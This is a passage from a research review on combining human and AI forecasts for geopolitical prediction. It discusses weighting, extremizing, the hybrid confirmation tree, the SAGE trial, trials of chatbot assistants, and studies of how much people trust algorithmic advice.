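Covariance is positive when the two tend to err in the same direction. In these invented cases, a much better algorithm reduces the person's value only slightly, from 48% to 44%, as long as their errors offset each other. The value nearly disappears only when the algorithm is both better and wrong in the same places as the person. If their errors are independent, even an algorithm ten times as accurate as the person would gain 9% from including that person's forecasts.

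The paper concludes that people will probably always improve predictions at least a little. The formulas allow this, but the improvement could be so small that an agency would lose it by getting the weight slightly wrong.

### Adding a language model to crowds and markets

Tiwari and colleagues tested the idea on 4,974 resolved yes/no questions, each of which already had an "external forecast." For 2,941 questions, this came from a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, and for 1,513 it came from a forecasting crowd. For the other 520, which asked about series such as economic figures and conflict events, the researchers averaged several statistical models. Four language models then gave their own probabilities without seeing the external ones. The researchers also recalibrated the external forecasts, so that the language models would not get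 credit for improvements that recalibration alone could produce.

The best language model had a Brier loss of 0.0946, which was 24.94% higher than the external forecasts' loss of 0.0757. Yet combining the external forecasts with all four models reduced the loss to 0.0732, a 3.35% improvement on the external forecasts alone (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). This gain of 0.0025 is small, about what a forecaster would get by removing an error of five percentage points from every forecast.

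The researchers went through the questions in date order and estimated the weights from earlier questions whose outcomes were known by then. For each source of questions, such as one market, they blended weights estimated from that source alone with weights estimated from all sources together. The two sets counted equally once a source had 50 resolved questions, while at ten the source's own weights counted for a sixth. An agency could treat a new analyst in the same way, starting with a weight that suits analysts in general and moving towards a personal one as outcomes come in. More elaborate methods of combining the forecasts scored slightly better, but not by a statistically detectable margin.

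The models helped some sources much more than others. They improved the score by 0.0048 at INFER, a crowd-forecasting platform, and by 0.0037 at Manifold, a prediction market. At Polymarket, another prediction market, the gain was 0.0004, and its interval included zero. Participation seems to matter, since the four models together got an average weight of 20% on the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation and 3% on the busiest quarter. A busy market may already reflect any information a model could add, although the researchers point out that the link between participation and weight is only a correlation. If this explanation is right, governments should expect models to help most on obscure questions with few forecasters.

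The 72 questions closest to geopolitics came from ACLED, a database of conflict events, and the external forecast for them was statistical. Combining the forecasts lowered the score on these questions from 0.155 to 0.149, but with so few questions the interval for the change again included zero.

In a second run, the researchers showed the models the external forecast before asking for a probability. The models' own forecasts became more accurate, with their score improving from 0.102 to 0.098, but they contributed less to the mixture. Their combination value fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. The correlation between their forecasts and the external ones rose from 0.60 to 0.84, which looks like copying, though the experiment can't prove that copying was the whole cause. An analyst who sees the machine's number first might well copy it too. This is another reason, besides keeping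 analysts in practice, to collect the human and machine forecasts separately.

The models' stated confidence did not indicate when they would beat the external forecast. When a question on which a model beat that forecast was paired with one on which it lost, the model was more confident on the first between 46% and 50% of the time, no better than chance. An estimate based on past results correctly identified the first question 68% of the time. These figures may not apply to people, but they are a reason against letting one forecaster overrule another simply for being sure.

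The study has considerable limits. The four models were small open ones, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Meta's Llama family, and they couldn't search for news. A leading system with search might add more. The models also produced their forecasts after the events. Their training data officially ended at least 31 days before each forecast date, which reduces the risk that they had learned the outcome but doesn't rule it out. The researchers set aside 1,173 later questions, starting on 26 February 2026, as a separate test. The gain there was about the same, at 0.0023, but the interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049, so the test doesn't independently confirm the result. It covered 947 separate events and the researchers estimated that it needed about 1,800, so few agencies could check a gain of this size on their own questions.

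Tiwari and colleagues mainly tested adding a model to human or market forecasts, and in their data the model was less accurate. This is the biggest limit on what their results show about human control. They did not measure whether adding a less accurate person improves a more accurate model's forecasts. The formula implies that it can, because it does not depend on which forecaster is human.

Mellers and colleagues describe a study that comes closer, although its subject was medicine. Forecasters estimated base rates and probabilities of success for clinical trials of vaccines and treatments, and a statistical method combined their estimates with other inputs. In two six-month tournaments, this hybrid beat the statistical model alone. They also cite work on the six US presidential elections from 1992 to 2012, in which averaging experts, polls, models and a betting market was more accurate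 than using any one of the four. Both results support keeping human forecasts in the combination. However, the statistical models couldn't use the written material the experts had read, and six elections are a very small sample.

### Extremizing and shared information

A weighted average lies between the lowest and highest forecasts in it, provided no weight is negative. Sometimes the right answer lies outside that range, so the Good Judgment Project extremized its crowds' forecasts by raising the odds to a power. The right exponent depends on how much evidence the forecasters share.

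If two forecasters both start at 50% and separate evidence moves each of them to 70%, each piece of evidence has multiplied the odds by 7/3. Someone with both pieces would multiply by 7/3 twice, so the exponent on the odds should be 2, which gives 84%. If both forecasters had read the same report, the exponent should be 1. If their evidence only partly overlaps, it should be between 1 and 2.

Mellers and colleagues add that extremizing helps more when the forecasters collectively know a great deal. They also describe an algorithm that extremizes more when a minority of forecasts is far out on one side. It improved accuracy on the project's data, presumably because some people in the minority knew something the majority didn't. The algorithm had no information about who was in the minority or how good their track records were.

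Pushing forecasts away from 50% makes sense only if the forecasters started near 50%. Wars and coups usually have much lower base rates. Suppose two analysts start from a base rate of 10%, and independent evidence moves each to 30%. Each piece of evidence has multiplied the odds by nearly 4, so together they justify a forecast of 62%. A rule that pushes away from 50% with an exponent of 2 would instead lower the forecast from 30% to 16%, even though both pieces of evidence raised the probability. The project's tournaments mostly avoided very unlikely events, so its success is weak evidence that its rule would work for rare disasters. A safer rule would push away from the base rate, but someone would have to choose the reference class used to estimate it.

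The same reasoning applies to an analyst paired with an AI forecaster. If both forecasts draw on the same newspapers, their agreement is weak evidence and an average is good enough. If the analyst's forecast instead comes from a private conversation with a foreign minister, and the two forecasts agree, the combined forecast should be more extreme than either one.

### Two people to overrule a machine

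Estimating weights takes a record of resolved questions, which a new forecasting unit doesn't have. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a scheme that needs no such record, though it works only for yes/no answers:

1. A person and a machine each answer the question without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person answers, and that answer is final.

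Every final answer therefore has the support of at least one person, but it differs from the machine's answer only if both people, asked separately, contradict the machine.

Suppose that each person is right with probability *h* and the machine with probability *m*, all independently. The tree gets the right answer if the first person and the machine are both right, or if exactly one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. The probability of this is

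*hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*mh*.

If people are right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, the tree is right 82.6% of the time, more often than either the machine alone or a majority vote of three people (78.4%). The tree needs an average of 1.38 people per question, compared with 2.42 for the majority vote if the third person votes only to break a tie.

If the machine is right 90% of the time, the tree's accuracy rises to 86.8%, which is worse than using the machine alone. The tree does worse than the machine once the machine's accuracy passes 84%, because two people who are each right 70% of the time are right 84% of the time when they independently agree. (The calculation is the same as for the two forecasters with separate evidence.) Above that level, the machine's forecast should be used even when both people disagree with it.

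Berger and colleagues tried the scheme on six existing sets of human and machine answers, two of them geopolitical. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition set had 52 questions, 111 people and a time-series model. The ForecastBench set had 422 questions, 500 people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers ran the tree for the possible pairs of people on each question. The tree was more accurate than the three-person majority by 10.4 percentage points in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition set and 4.5 in the ForecastBench set. In all six sets, it also beat majority votes of 15 people.

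But in all six sets the machine alone beat the tree, probably because people's errors weren't independent. In both geopolitical sets, people's answers correlated more with one another's than with the machine's, so the second person often repeated the first one's mistake.

The results thus support using the tree over a committee, but not over the machine alone. An agency that cared only about accuracy would have dropped both people. An agency that needed human approval for legal or political reasons would have made fewer mistakes with the tree than with a vote, and needed fewer people.

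The test has weaknesses as a guide for governments. Both groups of forecasters were recruited online, not from intelligence agencies or among superforecasters. The researchers also converted every human probability into a "yes" or "no", depending on whether it was above or below 50%. For the embassy that should take precautions when the risk of attack is above 2%, forecasts of 1% and 3% would both have become "no". An agency could set the machine to answer "yes" whenever its probability is above 2%. A "yes" from either person would then be enough to raise the alarm, which would catch more attacks but produce more false alarms. However, the people would also have to say whether the risk is above 2% instead of whether they expect an attack.

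### When people add nothing

Human contributors fared worse in a tournament on venture funding. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a draft paper, studied predictions about 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website. Language models, 346 managers recruited online and three investors with MBA training all predicted which projects would raise the most. They made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the fundraising was still open, so nobody could have known the results. All of them used the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words.

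The researchers scored each predicted ranking by its correlation with the real one, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. The three investors ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking reached 0.19. Combining the best investor with the best model gave 0.67, which was lower than the model alone. The two best models together reached 0.77, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Csaszar and colleagues use the term "augmentation trap" for cases where a machine is far ahead on a well-defined task and human judgement as a final filter mostly reintroduces noise.

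The formula for the best weight explains the result once translated from Brier scores to correlations. If the combined ranking was a plain average, its score of 0.67 implies a correlation of about 0.58 between the investor's ranking and the model's, the highest the paper reports between an expert and a leading model. An investor whose ranking had no useful information beyond what it shared with the model's would then have scored 0.74 × 0.58, or 0.43. The real investor scored 0.45, so the model also got right almost everything the investor did, and their disagreements were nearly all noise (E[*de*] was close to zero). The investor's best weight would have been about 4%, rather than the 50% of a plain average, and even at 4% the combined score would still have rounded to 0.74.

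That is to be expected when both sides read the same 500 words. The investor had no information that the model lacked, such as a phone call with the founders or knowledge of a rival product. The tournament can't show how much an analyst's secret sources help, but it suggests that an analyst who works only from public reports may have very little to add to the forecasts of a machine that clearly outperforms the analyst.

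With only thirty projects, the difference between the best model and the best investor could have arisen by chance (p = 0.063). The ranking of the human forecasters also depended on how the researchers scored them. The managers' top five projects raised 85% as much money as the five that did best, while the best investor's top five raised only 50%, even though that investor's overall correlation was much better. The amounts ran from $10 to nearly $482,000, so this measure depends heavily on a few projects. Still, a good average score can hide a missed war, and weights that minimise the average error could likewise give too little influence to a forecaster who is mediocre overall but good at spotting the few events that matter most.

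### Overrides for particular kinds of question

The best weight can differ between kinds of question, so a default rule against overriding the machine can have exceptions. The combination that Tiwari and colleagues tested improved by 0.0011 when it used separate weights for each source instead of one set for all. If a person's best weight is above a half on some kind of question, and the alternative is to use the machine's number unchanged, the person should be allowed to overrule the machine on those questions.

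Hong and colleagues work out when a less accurate forecaster can still improve the result. They assume that people are more accurate than the algorithm in "atypical" cases, such as a financial crash, where past data are misleading, and that the algorithm is more accurate in ordinary ones. The person takes over whenever a case looks atypical, and sometimes mistakes an ordinary case for an atypical one. In their example, a person's squared error is a tenth of the algorithm's in atypical cases and four times the algorithm's in ordinary ones, and a person's squared error in an atypical case is twice the algorithm's in an ordinary one. Each justified takeover then removes six times as much error as a mistaken one adds, so people could make nearly six mistaken takeovers for every justified one and still improve the forecasts.

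This test is much more lenient towards human judgement than Meehl was, because it assumes a tenfold human advantage in atypical cases. Suppose people are only one and a half times as accurate in those cases, with everything else unchanged. A mistaken takeover then reduces accuracy three times as much as a justified one improves it, so people would have to be right about more than three cases for every one they got wrong. An AI forecaster that reads the news may well have cut the human advantage to about this level, or removed it. An analyst who has declared 20 cases atypical and been right about five of them would pass the test if the advantage were tenfold, but fail it badly if the advantage were one and a half times.

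## Randomised trials of people forecasting with machine help

The combinations tested so far mostly mixed forecasts that people and machines had made separately. An agency is more likely to show its analysts the machine's forecast and then ask for their own, and old records can't show how people respond to that. Csaszar and colleagues, who gained nothing by averaging an investor's ranking with a model's, say that people and models might do better by working together during the prediction. A randomised trial is the way to find out, because chance decides who gets the machine's help and the groups should otherwise be alike. The largest such trial on geopolitical questions took place in 2019, before language models could forecast usefully.

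### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA planned the Hybrid Forecasting Competition as a sequel to its tournaments of 2011 to 2015. Its programme manager described the plan to prospective teams in a slide presentation, *HFC Proposers' Day* (Goldstein, 2016). The teams would combine people with statistical models and try to beat the best crowd methods from the earlier tournaments. They would face 350 to 500 questions a year, more than three times as many as before, so that they would have to decide where to use human attention.

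The plan excluded models that worked without people, because in the intelligence community "the analyst will always be in the loop". IARPA had therefore decided before the competition began that people would keep some control. The trials could show whether machines improve a system run by people, but IARPA did not design them to show whether adding people improves an automated one.

*Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports how one team's system, SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events), performed in the second of two trials, from April to November 2019. The trial had 398 questions, which stayed open for 87 days on average. Their topics included elections, battle deaths, piracy, flu cases, exchange rates and earthquakes. About half were yes/no questions, and the rest had three to five possible answers.

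The forecasters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs. They earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts, and the most accurate could win prizes of up to $200. SAGE had 547 of them, whom the researchers randomly assigned to three groups:

- 190 people saw charts of past data and relevant news articles.
- 158 people saw the same material, plus the forecast of an ARIMA model drawn on the chart.
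- 199 people could also adjust the forecast, by choosing another model, changing the range of data it used, or entering their own expected value and spread.

Charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 of the questions. On the other 221, the three groups had much the same information.

A control group of 538 people from the same pool answered the questions on a different website, run by IARPA's evaluation team, that had no charts or model forecasts. Any difference between this group and SAGE's users could therefore come from the websites as well as from the machine help. The comparison among SAGE's own three groups doesn't have this problem.

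The competition's rules made it hard to build accurate models. Teams had to automate their models fully, with no tuning by hand for particular questions, and sometimes learned of a new data source only a couple of hours before the questions based on it opened. Simple methods worked best. Of the SAGE team's 28 candidate models, the best one averaged an ARIMA forecast with one from exponential smoothing, a method that gives recent values more weight than old ones, and it clearly beat a neural network.

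### Where SAGE's advantage came from

SAGE and the control group each had 40 official slots, and each slot could combine the forecasts by a different rule. SAGE's best slot scored 0.3065 and the control group's best scored 0.3398 on the 0 to 2 scale, equivalent to 0.153 and 0.170 on the scale used elsewhere here. SAGE's error was about 10% lower, and the standardised difference was small (*d* = 0.126). These scores aren't comparable with those from the earlier tournaments, because the questions were different and many had more than two answers.

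Picking the best of 40 slots after the results are known overstates how well both sides did, because which slot wins depends partly on luck. Both sides also had up to 60 experimental slots for riskier ideas, and the gap between the best of those was 0.027 instead of 0.033.

Benjamin and colleagues reanalysed the data, adding the parts of the winning method one by one to find out what had produced the gap.

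| What the forecast used | Advantage over the best control method (0 to 2 scale) | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Control group's forecasts, combined by SAGE's rule | 0.010 | 31% |
| The same rule, with SAGE users' forecasts added | 0.032 | 97% |
| Machine forecasts added as well | 0.033 | 100% |

Nearly a third of the advantage came from a better formula for combining human forecasts, which would have worked even if SAGE had included no models. The formula kept only the newest 40% of forecasts on a question. It gave more weight to people who had good records, revised often in small steps, or wrote longer explanations. It differed from competing methods mostly by extremizing less, especially early in the season.

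Another two thirds came from adding SAGE's users to the crowd, but it is unclear whether this helped because of the models or because the crowd was larger. The winning method used the control group's forecasts as well as SAGE's, so it drew on 1,085 people and about 153,000 forecasts, while the control group had 538 people and about 80,000 forecasts. A crowd twice as large cancels out more individual noise, even if the newcomers are no better than the people already there. But about two thirds of SAGE's users could see model forecasts on some questions, so the models may have contributed through them. To separate the two explanations, IARPA would have needed to add another 547 people without machine help to the control group.

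The machine forecasts that went directly into the combination accounted for only the last 3%, or about 0.001. That probably understates their value, because overlapping contributions look smaller the later they are added. Benjamin and colleagues added the machine forecasts last, to a crowd of more than a thousand people, many of whom had already seen a model's forecast.

A more direct test used only the questions for which the team's strongest model was available. Crowds whose members could see a model's forecast had Brier scores 6% better than crowds whose members couldn't. Adding model forecasts when aggregating improved scores by another 2% to 3%. These gains were consistent throughout the competition, but none was statistically significant on its own. The trial is decent evidence that SAGE as a whole was better than the control system, but much weaker evidence that the models were the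 reason.

### Who gained from seeing the models

The results for individuals were less favourable to SAGE. Benjamin and colleagues standardised the scores on each question, so a score of zero is the average over everyone and the units are standard deviations. Lower scores are better.

| Group | Mean | Median | Best quarter scored at or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
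| Data charts | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Charts and model forecasts | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Adjustable models | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The control group, which had no help, had the best mean and median. The differences in the means are tiny, and the control group's website may have been easier to use, but the table provides no evidence that the average person forecast better when shown a model. The adjustable models didn't help either. The people who had them did best of the three SAGE groups overall, but they rarely used the controls and did not do well on the questions with charts, which were the only ones with a model to adjust.

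Benjamin and colleagues conclude that model forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. They cite the last column, where the group with charts and model forecasts did best. They also cite the questions with charts, on which skilled forecasters who saw model forecasts scored −0.618, compared with −0.545 in the control group.

This is plausible but not well established. Scoring in the best quarter of a group does not show that someone was already skilled. The group with model forecasts also had the most spread-out scores, with a standard deviation of 1.14, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 in the other groups. A wider spread makes the best quarter look better and the worst look worse. The pattern could therefore mean that skilled people made good use of the model, or just that the model made everyone's results more variable.

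The SAGE team randomly assigned some users to a cartoon-based course of about half an hour, which taught probabilistic reasoning, explained how each model worked, and warned against trusting models too much or too little. The others read popular articles about forecasting. The two groups had been about equally accurate before, but afterwards the trained group was more accurate by *d* = 0.56. This is much larger than SAGE's advantage of 0.126 over the control group, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first compares individuals and the second compares whole crowds. The course mixed general advice with advice about models, so it's unclear which of them helped. The result still suggests that an agency buying a forecasting model should give its users half an hour of training.

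### Models as insurance for thin crowds

On 153 questions, the researchers could compare the models with people who had not seen the models' forecasts. The models beat the average individual forecast but did slightly worse than the best method of combining human forecasts. The models and the crowd tended to do badly on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores, which made them worth combining. Benjamin and colleagues say the combination helped mainly by protecting against the worst errors, especially when the two sources disagreed.

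The protection was worth more when there were few human forecasters. SAGE's winning rule counted one model forecast as eight average human forecasters on questions with a time series, and as four on other questions. If the model counts as eight people and a question has 72 current forecasts from average forecasters, the model gets 10% of the weight. With eight such forecasts it gets half, and with no human forecasts its own forecast is issued unchanged. The rule therefore automatically gives the model more control when fewer people are forecasting.

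Benjamin and colleagues tested the effect of having fewer forecasters by deleting randomly chosen users from the data. The crowd's accuracy fell as human forecasts became sparser, but it fell less when the combination included model forecasts. They think the main advantage of the hybrid system is that it can cover more questions with the same number of people. For a ministry with five analysts and four hundred questions, that may matter more than a small improvement in accuracy on questions everyone already watches.

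Algorithms also saved labour by managing the forecasters. SAGE used a recommender system that ranked open questions for each user based on their past choices and results. Users who got these recommendations eventually had Brier scores about 7% better than those who saw a standard ranking. In a simulation that combined forecasts by plain averaging, the team periodically removed the worst forecasters and capped the number of forecasts on popular questions. This improved the Brier score from 0.397 to 0.375 on the 0 to 2 scale while using only 38% of the forecasts. The algorithm decided whose judgement to use and on which questions, without anyone having to see a machine's probability. This form of control is easy to overlook because people made every forecast.

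The worst model forecasts usually came from bad data. The OECD and OPEC revise old statistics when they release new ones, so a model could be fitted to outdated figures. A fault in the team's data platform also corrupted the counts of conflict events taken from the ACLED database. Errors like these tended to produce extreme forecasts, which were occasionally very good but more often terrible. The errors were also hard to spot without rebuilding a series by hand from its source. The team had tried to cover as many questions as possible, and concluded that it should have covered fewer and checked the data more carefully. This suggests that people who know what the figures should look like can help, even without much forecasting talent, by stopping a broken series before it reaches the model.

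### Assistants built on language models

SAGE's users could see a model's forecast but couldn't ask the model questions. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave people a chatbot with which they could discuss the forecasting question. The researchers recruited 1,152 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and collected their forecasts on 21 November 2023. The analysis covers the 991 who passed an attention check and used the chatbot.

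The chatbot had three versions. The first was OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the best models available, with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. The second was the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The third, for the control group, was an older, weaker model told not to give forecasts. None could search the internet.

Everyone forecast six quantities for the end of December, including the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean, the rouble's exchange rate, and the Bitcoin network's hash rate, a measure of its computing power. Since the answers were numbers, the researchers measured how far each forecast was from the truth, in units of the control group's standard deviation. The table also gives their measure of crowd accuracy, based on each group's medians.

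| Assistant | Individual error | Crowd error | Individual error without the Bitcoin question | Crowd error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Deliberately poor | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Weak, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

Across all six questions, the good assistant reduced individual error by 24% and the poor one by 28%, a difference that was not significant. (An earlier version of *AI-Augmented Predictions* put the gain at 23%.) This is strange, because when the researchers asked both assistants for forecasts directly, the poor one was further from the truth on every question. It overestimated arrivals across the Mediterranean by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one.

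A question about Bitcoin's hash rate explains much of this result. Many people seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars, which is a much smaller number. The poor assistant's forecasts were too high on every question, so on this one they moved people's forecasts in the right direction. When the researchers dropped the question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the poor one by 29%. They hadn't planned to drop it, so these figures are less trustworthy than the planned analysis, although their reason for dropping it is convincing.

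Even then, people did better with the bad assistant than with the weak chatbot. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing a question in numbers, with a partner that gives a definite forecast, makes people think harder. A simpler explanation is that seeing any roughly sensible number keeps people from making wild guesses. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes that the trial doesn't isolate the mechanism.

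The crowd results should concern an agency more than the individual ones. Without the Bitcoin question, people who used the poor assistant had smaller errors on average than the control group (0.47 against 0.67), but their crowd error was nearly twice as large (0.28 against 0.15). The assistant seems to have prevented the most extreme guesses while shifting everyone's forecasts in the same direction. Extreme guesses hardly affect a median, but an error that most of the group shares shifts it. An agency that checked only whether each analyst had improved would have missed the larger crowd error. With the Bitcoin question included, the poor assistant's group had the best crowd accuracy of the three groups, so Schoenegger and colleagues draw no general conclusion about crowds.

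The trial also found no sign that the assistants helped weak and strong forecasters by different amounts, but it measured skill with a few quick questions and could have missed a difference. In SAGE, by contrast, only the skilled forecasters seemed to gain.

The trial has two gaps on the question of control. No group forecast without an assistant, so the weak assistant may have made people's forecasts worse, though the researchers think this unlikely. The trial also didn't test whether people using the better assistant forecast more accurately than that assistant alone. It compared groups of people with each other, and the researchers checked the assistants' own forecasts against the truth only to see which assistant was better.

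The researchers warned that the benefit might not last, and compared forecasting to chess. By their account, people were much stronger than computers before 1994, a person working with a computer could make the difference for about ten years after that, and by the end of that period computers no longer needed the help. Goldstein's presentation had used chess to argue the opposite, citing a tournament in which two amateurs with three computers beat both grandmasters and a supercomputer. Machines have become much better at forecasting since 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes that claim about the best systems, although professional forecasters still beat the bots in Metaculus's tournament in spring 2026. Schoenegger and colleagues measured the gain for people using a late-2023 chatbot that couldn't read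 the news, so their result is weak evidence of how much a current system would help an analyst.

### Three ways of using a model

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study from Berkeley that used newer models. The main part had 78 people, just over half of them students, in 26 teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and 14 had access to one of four language models, the strongest of which was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each team answered ten questions drawn at random from a set of 30 on Polymarket, and each member entered their own forecast. The questions covered economics, business and international relations, and resolved between November 2025 and January 2026.

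Afterwards, Ming sorted the people who had used AI into three groups by how they used it. "Automators" adopted the model's answer with little thought. "Validators" already had an answer and used the model to check it. "Cyborgs" went back and forth with the model, typically exploring what might make the forecast wrong while the model handled the data.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score (lower is better) |
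|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Automators | 24 | 0.104 |
| Validators | 9 | 0.317 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone, average of four | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket's price | – | 0.035 |

Taken at face value, the table shows that a few people can improve on a good model, that most make it worse, and that checking your own opinion against a model is dangerous, since the Validators did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question. Ming reports that intellectual humility, curiosity and the ability to take another person's perspective distinguished the Cyborgs more than raw intelligence did.

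Nobody assigned the participants their styles. People who reason well about politics may be both more accurate and more inclined to argue with a model. If so, telling an Automator to behave like a Cyborg would do little to improve their forecasts. Ming acknowledges this and calls the comparisons between styles descriptive. The sorting may also be circular, because a conversation that led to a good forecast can look like better reasoning in hindsight. The paper doesn't report whether the person who sorted the participants knew their scores.

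The paper also doesn't say that teams were given the AI at random. Setting that aside, the comparison least affected by the sorting is between everyone who had AI and everyone who didn't. The AI users' average, weighted by the number in each of the three styles, is 0.136, which is slightly better than the 0.147 of people working alone and far worse than the models' 0.055. This average is the relevant figure for an employer who can't tell in advance who will turn out to be a Cyborg.

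Several details call for extra caution. The analysis treats team members as independent, although they worked together, so nine Cyborgs could amount to as few as three separate cases. Ming removed one participant for having a Brier score of −0.005, which is impossible for a squared error and suggests a fault in the data. The confidence interval for people without AI runs from 0.144 to 0.150, which implies that 35 people answering different sets of ten questions all got almost the same score, and that would be remarkable. Ming also says the Cyborgs matched or beat the market, but their average was slightly worse than the market's. The questions were live on Polymarket, so anyone who looked up the price could have come close to the market's score with no special reasoning, and Ming doesn't say whether participants were allowed to.

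In a side experiment worth following up, another 30 people used a weak model that gave no answers and only asked questions. The Cyborgs among them still scored 0.042, so they can't have been copying the model's forecast. The people who would probably have been Automators had nothing to copy and scored 0.149, the same as people without AI. Everyone hated the model, rating it 1 or 2 out of 10.

Ming is preparing a larger study that will assign the styles where feasible. A search found no randomised trials that gave forecasters a model released in 2026. To help settle who should control the forecast, such a trial would need to score people alone, the model alone, and people with the model on the same questions. The trial of chatbots did not score people alone or compare the model alone with people using it, while SAGE's models were much weaker than today's.

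### Better than the person, or better than both

Whether AI helps people is a separate question from whether people help AI, and research outside forecasting has found opposite answers to them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The combination beat the person alone by 0.64 in Hedges' *g*, which like *d* expresses a difference in standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

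The average combines gains and losses. When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat both, outperforming the person by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding the person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In more than 95% of these systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, which is presumably how most governments would want to use a forecasting machine.

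One of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows the split well, because it used the same design and an equally accurate AI for two tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were good at recognising birds could apparently also tell when the AI was wrong about a bird. With hotel reviews, people were barely better than chance, and they overruled the AI in the wrong cases. The researchers offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence that SAGE's models helped mainly skilled forecasters. If it is right, people would be best at correcting the machine on the tasks where they least needed its help, which weakens the case for relying on them as a safeguard.

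Comparing combinations with the better of the person and the AI is slightly unfair to the combinations, because luck helps decide which of the two looks better in a given experiment. But this would lower the result whichever was stronger, so it can't explain why combinations gained when the person was stronger and lost when the AI was. A more serious objection is that the experiments weren't about geopolitics, and in many of them the person had no private information to add.

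Those experiments also mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, which includes language models. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and checked small samples themselves. People working with AI beat people working alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The newer evidence comes from almost entirely different studies, so its agreement with the earlier results is impressive, though the tasks varied a great deal and the AI agents may have made mistakes that the checks missed.

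Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis included the AI working alone. The other 91% can show that a tool helps the person using it, but not whether that person improves on what the tool would do alone. The chatbot trial has the same limitation, so its headline gain is not evidence for keeping people in control of the forecast.

More accurate forecasts don't always lead to better results. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a bakery study in which AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but also lowered total sales. Someone still has to decide how to weigh shortages against waste. The paper also mentions a large retail field experiment in which fully automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the forecast was for the near future.

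A combination may do better if the person and the machine handle different parts of the job. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work in advance. They averaged a gain of 0.22 over the better of the person or the machine alone, which was not statistically significant. In an exploratory test, the 2026 analysis found better results in experiments with some division of labour (p = 0.031), but those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

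Goldstein's slides had suggested giving some kinds of geopolitical question to models and others to people. To do that, an agency has to know beforehand which questions the model will forecast better than people. The SAGE team looked for a rule but found no clear pattern by topic, type of data or anything else it tried. Late in the season, it trained an algorithm on the accumulated results. Given one question on which the model would beat the best human crowd method and one on which it would not, the algorithm picked the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was better at identifying model forecasts that would turn out clearly worse than giving every answer the same probability, with a success rate of 69%. The team thought that might have been enough to filter out likely bad forecasts, but the competition ended before it could try.

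## Experiments on whether people trust algorithmic forecasts

When an agency shows its analysts a machine's forecast and lets them decide how to use it, they may ignore a good forecast or copy a bad one. Psychologists have documented both responses, but for some years their findings seemed to conflict on which was more common.

### Weight of advice

In the usual experiment, people make an estimate, receive advice, and then make a second estimate. The weight of advice is the shift towards the advice divided by the distance to it:

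weight = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a coup at 40%, sees a machine forecast of 80%, and then moves to 50%. The analyst has moved 10 of the 40 points toward the machine's forecast, so the weight on that forecast is 0.25. The weight would be 0 if the analyst ignored the machine and 1 if the analyst copied it. This is the same *w* that determines how well a mixture of two forecasts scores, so researchers can in principle compare the weight people give to advice with the weight that would score best.

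People discount everyone's advice, so giving little weight to a machine's advice doesn't by itself show distrust of machines. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) explain in *Algorithm appreciation* that someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen person should generally move about halfway toward it, but people typically move only 30% to 35% of the way. A fair test therefore has to compare the machine's advice with the same advice from a person.

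The measure can also produce extreme values when the advice is close to the first estimate. An analyst who starts at 40%, hears 42% and moves to 45% has a weight of 2.5. Researchers usually count weights above 1 as 1 and weights below 0 as 0, which makes people who move away from the advice look the same as people who ignore it.

### Before and after a mistake

Logg and her co-authors gave people identical advice, labeled as coming either from other people or from an algorithm. Both labels were truthful because the advice was an average of earlier participants' estimates.

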